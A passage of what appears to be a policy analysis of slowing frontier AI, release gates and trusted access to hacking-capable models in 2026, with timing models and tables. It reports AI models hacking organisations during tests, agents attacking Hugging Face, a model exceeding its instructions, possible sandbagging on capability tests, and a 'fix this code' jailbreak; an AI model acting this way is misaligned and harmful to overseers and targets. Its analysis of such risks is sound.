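| Followers stay six months behind, but defences slip to month 36 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 6 months |
| Followers advance independently | 18 | 18 | 30 | 12 months |
| Followers advance independently, and defences slip to month 36 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 18 months |

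If followers can only copy the leaders, the slowdown delays wide availability by a year and the defenders finish in time. If followers advance on their own, the capability still becomes widely available in month 18. The leaders would not have it until month 24, so a follower would reach it first, and F would be 18. Society would then be unprotected for 12 months, as it would have been without the slowdown.

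A slowdown could also delay defences, because defenders rely on frontier models too. If followers are independent, that delay would increase the danger by lengthening the unprotected period from 12 months to 18. In practice, the leaders could avoid some of the delay by giving defenders their best models early, which requires control over access.

If defenders always start their 18 months of work only once the capability appears, delaying it to month 24 pushes their finish to month 42, and the unprotected period is again 12 months, even if followers only copy. Amodei makes a similar point about safety research. He thinks calls for a slowdown in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

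A slowdown does nothing about a capability that has already spread. The criminals who run ARTEX on downloadable DeepSeek models can keep using them no matter how slowly OpenAI and Anthropic train new models. But a slowdown can delay the next capability, such as the ability to carry out longer intrusions without help, which gives defenders more time to deal with the current one.

Halving the pace is also far more than anyone has promised. A six-week delay moves F by about 1.4 months. Even if every follower were delayed equally and the defenders kept to their schedule, the unprotected period in the base case would fall only from 12 months to 10.6.

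### Would followers slow down too?

If the leaders halved their speed while a follower kept its present pace, the follower would gain half a month on them every month. A follower that started six months behind would catch up after a year. Amodei accepts this limit, writing in the passage that opens Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian states without falling behind.

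But followers probably would not keep their present speed, since they owe part of it to the leaders. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of China, but that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if the American companies stopped altogether. A follower that takes 12 months to make the progress the leaders made in about six is moving at roughly half their speed. If the leaders halved their pace, that follower would never catch up through its own research, and copying would remain its fastest route to a new capability. The case with W = 30 would then be closer to the truth than the case with W = 18. However, this result is sensitive to the estimate, which is a judgement by people who favour pacing.

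ChinaTalk examined what Chinese developers would do if the United States restricted American companies' inputs, either by limiting their compute or by limiting their use of AI to automate research. It concluded that American companies would lose a sizable part of their lead but probably not all of it. It also concluded that delaying public releases would likely preserve the lead, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from.

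The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth a 13-month lead, which works out to a little over three months per doubling. At that rate, American companies would lose about three months of their lead if they had half as much compute for development, and six and a half months if they had a quarter as much. The larger loss would erase nearly all of the seven-month lead that Epoch AI measures. The actual losses would probably be smaller, because followers would also have less to copy.

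mtslive, in *America First*, puts the point more simply: Chinese developers may be racing to keep up, but if they depend on frontier models for their progress, they will not necessarily take over when those models improve more slowly. That dependence could weaken. Followers already do some of their own research, and leading developers are trying to stop distillation. If they succeed, followers will progress more slowly but will also be less affected by a slowdown among the leaders. Good controls on distillation would thus delay W while making pacing less useful for delaying it further.

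Nobody has yet observed how followers respond to a deliberate slowdown. The effects of the first one may be hard to isolate, because the United States has tightened its chip restrictions at the same time. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president has warned of slower model training. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, a shortage of chips could explain it as well as a shortage of new American models to copy.

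The comparison with China also leaves out much of the misuse problem. An attacker can use a downloadable model from any country, whether or not its developer leads the world. Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, so an exempt American company behind the frontier could still publish a model with the dangerous capability.

### Objections to pacing

Häggström thinks Anthropic's delays are trivial. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. If nothing progressed during each 14-day wait, the company would gain 84 days. The same calculation with Amodei's proposed legal minimum gives 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months, which is within the extra year or two he hopes for. Both figures are too high, because human researchers and older models would keep working during the wait.

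Amodei's reply is that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. That would matter more if AI began to build models much faster. If the next model would otherwise take T days to build and a company must first wait w days, the wait adds at most w/T to the total time:

| Building time without a wait | Added by 14 days | Added by 60 days | Added by 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
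| 180 days | 8% | 33% | 50% |
| 60 days | 23% | 100% | 150% |
| 30 days | 47% | 200% | 300% |

Anthropic's wait adds very little time if a model takes six months to build, but could add almost half as much again if it takes one month. A waiting period is therefore a reasonable way to slow runaway self-improvement, but a weak way to gain time against misuse today. The AI Futures Project notes that its nine-month rule has the same property, and thinks this might win over people who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen, since the rule would affect them little if they were right.

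Outsiders also cannot check the promises, as Tech Trenches complained about the pre-training delay. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that they can discover things no outsider could. But Anthropic kept much of the evidence behind METR's estimate confidential for commercial reasons, according to a TechCrunch report that Diario TI summarises. Mowshowitz, writing about the November essay, says that developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that anyone could design a risk report that a determined company could not game.

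Stronger rules might help, such as the AI Futures Project's proposal to have auditors inspect how companies use their compute, and to protect and interview whistleblowers. Auditors can check a quota of computing time more easily than a claim about intentions, but they would still have to recognise a customer that was secretly producing training data for the developer.

Even an honest company and a well-placed auditor need a way to measure capabilities. Lambert argued on the ChinaTalk podcast that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. This is a serious problem for a law built on capability thresholds, because scores vary with the choice of benchmark and a developer could train its model to do badly on the test to avoid a threshold. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect such deliberate underperformance, partly by retraining the model on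 the tested tasks to reveal hidden ability.

OpenAI proposes using *perplexity* alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, which Amodei welcomed as a step towards a common measure. Perplexity may work for pacing because it measures general ability, but it is less useful for assessing misuse risk, because a small specialised model can have a dangerous skill without predicting general text well. Rules based on dates avoid some of the difficulty of measuring capability, because an auditor can establish when a model finished training without knowing exactly how capable it is. Amodei's version would still require a judgement about whether the model is "significantly" better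 than earlier ones.

Competition also makes it hard to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to its rivals, while they keep developing more capable models. OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September hurt it competitively, and that it did not know whether other developers followed comparable standards.

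A law that applied to every American frontier company would remove this problem within the United States. Häggström argues that Anthropic should not wait for one, because a company on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. Amodei rejects a halt because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The dispute depends largely on whether one company's withdrawal would slow everyone or only change who leads. A unilateral halt would do little to reduce misuse unless followers depended on that company in particular, since they can also copy its rivals.

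Some critics suspect that the leading companies want to hold back their competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, accuses Anthropic of lobbying for a law that would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, today's frontier models are trained with about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much. Sacks argues that the lower figure would burden start-ups that merely adapt an open-weight model. It would also fit poorly with Amodei's statement that the law should cover only frontier companies. But the lower threshold would help against misuse, because it would cover more of the small models that reach dangerous abilities later.

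Finally, a slowdown delays benefits along with dangers. Amodei takes this seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. He answers that progress will still seem fast, and that a disaster could do far more harm than a delay. The loss also depends on what companies slow down. During a waiting period, doctors and scientists could go on using existing models, and the AI Futures Project's quotas would free up more computing power for that use. They would have to wait longer for better models, as would people who use AI to defend computer networks.

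### Responses in Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's September essay. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces". In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) wrote that Congress was divided and had done little, and thought major legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident.

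The administration has since accepted parts of the safety programme without accepting the slowdown. In late September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

China has pursued its own rules for AI and does not appear to have taken a public position on pacing AI development. After a summit in September, the United States announced a continuing dialogue with China and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. The Chinese government confirmed the dialogue under the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The channel could help both governments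 respond to an attack, but it does not commit either to slow down.

Qian doubts that a longer American lead would persuade Washington to accept pacing. When Qian asked people there how far ahead the United States would have to be before it felt comfortable with pacing, nobody had a clear answer. Many of their fears concerned Chinese advantages that would matter little during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but having more of it cannot make up for a lack of advanced chips. If people in Washington treat any Chinese strength as a reason to keep racing, no lead in AI will persuade them to slow down.

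The US government has been much more willing to restrict access than to slow capability growth. By July, its export controls had caused Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers after officials found that the model had similar capabilities.

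## Testing or holding back models before release

Governments and companies can also let development continue and control only when outsiders get access to a new model. Under a *release gate*, the developer releases a finished model only if its test results are good enough. Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that companies could withhold new capabilities while continuing their research.

A release gate delays public access while the developer's own capability keeps growing. If a company holds every new model for four months, the public is always four months behind the company, but both improve at the same rate. Pacing capability growth slows improvement for both. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023. At that rate, a company that held each model for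 four months would usually have two or three finished but unreleased models. Its researchers could use the newest one to build the next, unless a waiting period also applied to internal use.

Testing or holding back a model before release guards against misuse better than against loss of control. It keeps the model from everyone except insiders and thieves, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July.

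### How a release gate works

Testing models before release requires a rule for which models to test. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes testing every model above a compute threshold. Developers can work out in advance whether such a rule applies to them, but it misses small models that reach a dangerous ability later. President Trump's executive order of 2 June uses measured ability instead. Officials develop classified benchmarks of hacking skill, and the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. This could catch a capable small model, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the order covers it. The threshold also concerns only hacking, so the order would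 not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

Developers already test their own models. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks it would be insane not to, but doubts that the tests constrain developers. The US government's CAISI provides a second check by testing whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar agreements from 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. The agreements are voluntary, and Meta was not one of the five companies.

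News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. Testing those versions shows the most that someone could get from a model by stealing it or by using a *jailbreak* (a trick that gets past the safeguards). Testers also need the finished product to find out how hard the safeguards are to get past. A hosted model with dangerous underlying abilities could reasonably pass if its safeguards were strong enough.

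Testing a model's hacking skill can itself cause harm. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several tests that went wrong. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, in one case by guessing passwords. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. A law that required more testing would also have to require secure environments for it.

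The hardest part is deciding which test results should block a release, because the skills that help attackers also help defenders. This problem was central to the government's shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Mowshowitz explains in *AI #173* that Amazon had told officials Fable could be jailbroken by asking it to "fix this code". Fable refused to hack a server on request, but it would repair flaws in code that a user supplied, and the user could work back from the repair to an attack. Officials wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak before Fable came back. Mowshowitz replied that the company could not do so without making Fable bad at programming, and that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 easily found the same flaws.

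Blocking a model protects nobody if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, so it makes sense to compare what an attacker can do with the new model and with existing tools alone. But if every company may release a model that is only slightly better than its rivals' models, the industry can reach any level of danger in small steps. A fixed limit, such as a ban on releasing any model that can complete a certain simulated attack, would prevent this, but it would also keep blocking models long after criminals had equally good ones.

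Someone then has to decide whether to release the model. A company that makes this decision itself loses revenue with every week of delay. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block or deter a release based on a third party's assessment. The power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. He also asks for protection against political favouritism, which Anthropic had particular reason to want. Tom's Hardware reports that in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk because it would not relax its limits on autonomous weapons. CAISI's director, a former Anthropic researcher, had also just left after four days in the job, amid White House concern about his ties to the company.

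A model that passes may go to a few vetted partners before its general release. If a model fails, the developer can strengthen its safeguards and test again, or keep it inside the company. Passing should not be final, because users find jailbreaks that testers missed. Amodei wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to reverse a release just as the FAA can ground aircraft already in service. Reversal is possible for a hosted model, as the Fable shutdown proved, but not for one that people have downloaded.

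### Rules in the United States and Europe

Under the June order, the US government may examine a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners" and, after them, to the public. A rejected draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). With 49 days between releases, a 90-day review would often still be under way when the developer finished its next model.

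Companies do not have to take part. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, quotes a clause that rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that the arrangements could still become something companies are expected to follow. The Fable shutdown later in June makes this more likely. Officials used export controls to do what the order gave them no power to do, which gives companies good reason to volunteer.

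The administration finished the details of the voluntary scheme by its deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration had still not published them as of 10 September. Without a public standard, outsiders cannot tell whether a model has passed a demanding test or an easy one.

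Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would place more duties on larger developers, including independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Licensed private organisations would compete to do the checking, and the government could revoke the licence of any that did it badly. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent. If Fathom reads the bill correctly, it would be a weak way to hold back dangerous models, because an audit could expose one well before the government could act. Competition might also favour lenient checkers if developers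 choose their own.

Other plans in Congress go further. Senate negotiators have drafted provisions that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell wants independent audits to confirm that a model meets federal safeguards before its release. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that senators left for their pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. House Democrats, who won a majority in November, have promised to make AI regulation a priority. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless the current Congress passes it.

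Anthropic's lobbying has been more cautious than Amodei's essays. In October, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discussed a leaked draft bill that the company had given to Congress. One critic, Nathan Calvin, thought the bill set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Mowshowitz doubted that it was better than no bill, given how much state law it would have replaced.

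The European Union's AI Act, which is already binding, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (partly by trying to make it misbehave) and reduce the risks, but it does not need the Commission's permission to release the model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore remove a hosted model from the European market, but criminals elsewhere could still use it.

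| Rule or proposal | Who tests | Government power over release | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June 2026 | US government, for hacking skill | None, only early access by agreement | In force, voluntary |
| Amodei's June proposal | Government agency or authorised private testers | Can block or reverse a release | Proposal by a company |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Late intervention, on Fathom's account | House bill, not law |
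| EU AI Act | Developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Binding, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

### Models that companies have held back

Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026 to prevent misuse. In April it announced that selected partners would get the model so they could strengthen their defences before it became more widely available, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. About 50 partners joined the programme, Project Glasswing, and Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown software flaws. According to R&D World, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

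These numbers are impressive, but most are for flaws found rather than flaws repaired. The programme also began about halfway through the four-month hold, so unless the partners had earlier access, they had exclusive access to the model for only about two months.

The release pause that Anthropic announced on 30 November is also about misuse. The company stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests and answers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Johnson treats this pause and the six-week delay to pre-training as one decision, but The Straits Times reports them separately. The pause keeps existing models from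 the public, while the training delay postpones a model that does not exist yet.

Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring and controls. It probably did this more because of what the model might do on its own than because employees might misuse it.

Amodei calls these delays costly, and they may become harder to bear because Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes both the company's safety values and the pressure to satisfy Wall Street. If Anthropic does not publish the standard its classifiers must meet, outsiders will not know whether it ended the pause because the safeguards were ready or because investors were impatient.

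OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of an alignment problem. The company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and KTVU reports that it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. The danger was that the model would exceed its instructions while working for an honest customer. Holding it back protects customers and anyone whose computers it might have entered while working for them. OpenAI still has the model, however, so the risk from using it internally remains.

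### What a four-month hold achieves

The base case of the timing model has F = 12, W = 18 and D = 30, which leaves society unprotected for 12 months. Suppose that the developer now holds the model back for four months. F is still 12, because the model exists whether or not the public has it. If followers cannot learn to reproduce the capability until the release, W moves to month 22. If defenders get the model immediately and use it so well that they finish four months sooner, D moves to month 26:

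Unprotected period = 26 − 22 = 4 months

The four-month hold shortens the period of danger by eight months because it delays attackers and speeds up defenders. Pacing can also delay attackers, but it does not give defenders a better model in the meantime.

It is optimistic to expect defenders to save four months. They already start work in month 12 in the base case, so early access has to make them faster rather than merely let them start on time. A developer might achieve this by lending them engineers and paying for their computing. The result is very different if it does not:

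| Case | W | D | Unprotected period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | 18 | 30 | 12 months |
| Hold, and defenders finish four months sooner | 22 | 26 | 4 months |
| Hold, and defenders keep to their schedule | 22 | 30 | 8 months |
| Hold, and defenders cannot start until the release | 22 | 34 | 12 months |
| An equally capable open-weight model is already public in month 12, with or without a hold | 12 | 30 | 18 months |

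A company that withholds its model from everyone, including defenders who need it, gains nothing, because attack and defence both start four months later. When an equally capable model is already public, holding back a new one does not change W. The developer could still cut the unprotected period from 18 months to 14 by helping defenders finish by month 26, but it could do this without delaying its release.

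A rival's model with the same skill can undermine a hold even if it is hosted rather than open-weight, because criminals can try to get past the rival's safeguards and followers can train on the model's answers. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. An equivalent model released during a four-month hold would therefore most likely come from another American company. For example, GPT-5.5's jump in hacking ability came in April, while Anthropic was still holding back Mythos. A gate that applied to every American frontier company would avoid much of this problem.

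### Effects on followers and the public

A delayed release also deprives followers of a model to learn from, as ChinaTalk pointed out. The benefit lasts only until followers have another way to get the capability. Let R be the month of release, c the number of months a follower needs to copy the model and publish the result, and I the month in which some follower would get there independently. Then:

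W = min(R + c, I)

where "min" picks the earlier date. In the base case, R = 12 and c = 6, so copying makes the capability widely available in month 18. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that independent development would take until month 21. A four-month hold moves the copying date to month 22, but W moves only to 21. If defenders finish in month 26, the unprotected period is five months rather than four. Holding the model for a whole year would leave W at 21.

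Followers use frontier models to write code and run experiments, so when they could develop a capability independently may depend on what the leaders release. If every leading company held back its models, that could delay independent development as well as copying. But a company that keeps several unreleased models also has more for thieves to steal.

The main argument against long holds is that they leave the public less informed and concentrate capability inside a few companies. Legislators, independent researchers and most defenders would judge AI by models several months out of date. Toner's adaptation buffer would shrink, because people learn what is coming partly by using new models. A long hold could make a capability seem to arrive suddenly, even though its developer had known about it for months.

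While a release gate keeps new models from the public, the company could use its best models to do research, find security flaws or compete with its own customers. In his June essay, Amodei warns that powerful AI could allow a sudden seizure of power that gets around democratic oversight. He discusses this mainly as a danger from governments, but a company with a large private lead or a security agency that sees every model first raises a similar concern. A release gate does the opposite of the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, which would probably put new models in public hands first.

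A company can partly answer this objection by withholding a model but publishing its test results and letting embedded evaluators check them. Publishing the results does help followers, who work faster once they know that something is possible, as the quick imitation of AlphaFold 2 showed. But test results reveal much less than a release would, because they give followers no answers to train on, and defenders can use them to learn what to prepare for.

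## Limiting who may use a hosted model, and for what

A company that has released a hosted model can still decide who gets which answers, because every request passes through its servers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has strict safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small number of organisations that Anthropic trusted to use it for defence. Any extra help Mythos might give a criminal would come from the difference in safeguards, since the underlying model is the same.

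### From the account to the answer

The provider can turn someone away when they open an account. It may ask for only an email address and a payment card, or it may demand proof of identity and employment. Classifiers then check the customer's requests and the model's answers. Training also makes the model decline dangerous tasks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when Fable's classifiers block a request, the company passes it to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and tells the user. So when the classifiers block a request by mistake, the user often still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one.

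A classifier that checks one request at a time can miss an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. Providers therefore also search past conversations for patterns of misuse, which requires keeping those conversations. Anthropic stores Fable customers' data for 30 days for this reason, and admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy harms its relations with customers. A provider that finds misuse can close the account, retrain the classifier or, as a last resort, withdraw the model from everyone.

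Some simple arithmetic shows why a good classifier still needs the other measures. Suppose that it stops 99% of harmful requests and that each attempt is independent of the last. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99^n

which is about 10% for ten attempts and 50% for 69. A provider that closes the account after ten blocked requests keeps the attacker near the lower figure, unless the attacker can simply open another account. An identity check makes the next account harder to get. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures and a classifier may recognise every variant of the same trick, but persistence generally helps the attacker.

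### One request from two people

A user may ask the model to find flaws in software, either to repair them or to break in. Anthropic sorts such requests into four classes: benign, low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and prohibited.

If a member of the public asks Fable to repair a simple or already identified flaw, the request is benign and should go through. Searching for flaws that other models could find is low-risk. Anthropic means to allow many of these searches but knowingly blocks a large fraction of them as a "safety margin" to reduce the chance of missing something worse. Searching for flaws that other widely available models cannot find is high-risk, and Fable's classifiers should block it, along with requests to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Writing ransomware is prohibited outright because it helps attackers far more than defenders.

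The boundary between low and high risk is hard to enforce because no one knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone finds it. The classifier has to estimate that difficulty from the request and the start of the model's response.

A professional tester may make exactly the same high-risk request as a criminal. They differ in who they are and whether the software's owner has given permission, and the text of a request cannot prove either. When Anthropic published its four classes, it said it would block high-risk requests to Fable until it could better limit access to people it knew to be legitimate. In October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes who may apply, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* describes the checks.

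| Tier | Who may apply | Checks | Work it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Identity | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Company verification, controlled credentials, a login that resists phishing | Authorised attacks on systems, testing exploits |
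| Specialized | A small group authorised to test safety-critical systems | Joint vetting with the US government | Attacks on power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers, for testing |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.1. A hospital's security team in the Defense tier could use it to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, and a testing company in the Red Team tier could also check whether an exploit works. A self-employed tester could go no higher than the Defense tier, however good their record.

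An identity check establishes who holds an account, but not what they intend to do or who is using it. ARTEX agents already steal credentials for AI services, and an account with fewer safeguards would be more worth stealing than an ordinary one. This is presumably why the Red Team tier has stricter login rules.

Providers can also restrict what a model is used for, rather than who uses it. Since August, Anthropic has run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code for flaws (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers can use the model for this scanning but can't ask it for anything else.

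### What Project Glasswing found and what maintainers fixed

Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April, was Anthropic's first large experiment with trusted access. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations joined them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June it added 150 organisations, some in power, water and healthcare. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

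While the partners searched their own software, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and use. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in these projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them.

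Repairs have come much more slowly:

| Flaws counted | Found or reported | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 |
| Open-source flaws of any severity that it had reported by 22 May | 1,596 | 97 |
| Flaws that partners found from April to July, plus Anthropic's own open-source finds to October | About 135,000 | More than 9,300 |
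| Open-source flaws of any severity, in Anthropic's figures of 30 November | 5,087 | 629 |

The figures 1,596 and 97 come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the final row comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Anthropic compiled the 135,000 figure largely from a survey that only 33 organisations answered, and it thinks the true number is at least five times higher. One patch may repair several flaws, so the third row does not give an exact repair rate.

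In its defense, Anthropic reasonably pointed out in May that maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before it publishes a flaw, and that some fix flaws without announcing the fixes. But it also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

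Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs in open-source projects by early September, so maintainers completed about 200 more over the autumn. At that pace, they would need four or five years to deal with the other 4,458 flaws in the November figures, even if nobody found new ones. They may speed up as deadlines expire, and many of the flaws are minor.

Outsiders have trouble checking these numbers. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck follows Anthropic's public ledger of findings, and noticed in September that it listed only 202 repairs when the dashboard showed 421. His comparison in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) also suggests that Claude overrates severity. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

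VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, concluding that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It counts 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source code by 2 November, against 217 repairs in the ledger, and about 1,650 findings that duplicate somebody else's. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had published 34 reports from one of Anthropic's scanning services and had rejected 19 of them as not being security flaws. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic. That does not quite show that the danger was exaggerated, because exploitation would also be low if defenders repaired flaws before attackers learned of them.

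The low number of repairs also understates how many flaws companies fix in their own code, as Mozilla did with Firefox. In Claude Security's first three weeks, business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Much of the benefit therefore came from having staff to make the repairs rather than from privileged access to Mythos.

Trusted access is worth the trouble only if the restricted model is better than the public ones. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust data it will not release. Later tests by Anthropic suggest that Mythos is better. The company gave nine models the source code of older software that contained 21 known bugs, without telling them what to look for. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug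 tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 rediscovered five bugs and Mythos 5.2 rediscovered fifteen. Newer models had probably seen some of the bugs in training, but of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Mythos 5.2 still found five and Opus 4.5 found one. The sample is small, and Anthropic tested its own products. Opus 4.5 is also about a year old, so the lead over current public models is probably narrower.

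OpenAI also restricts access to some models. R&D World reports that it limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners and, because of biosecurity concerns, placed similar restrictions on its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* mentions that Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists as well as one for security. A restricted biology model poses a harder problem than a restricted hacking model. A software company can patch a flaw that Mythos finds, but there may be no comparable fix if a vetted biologist learns how a pathogen could become more dangerous.

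### The order to cut off foreign users

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The department told the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

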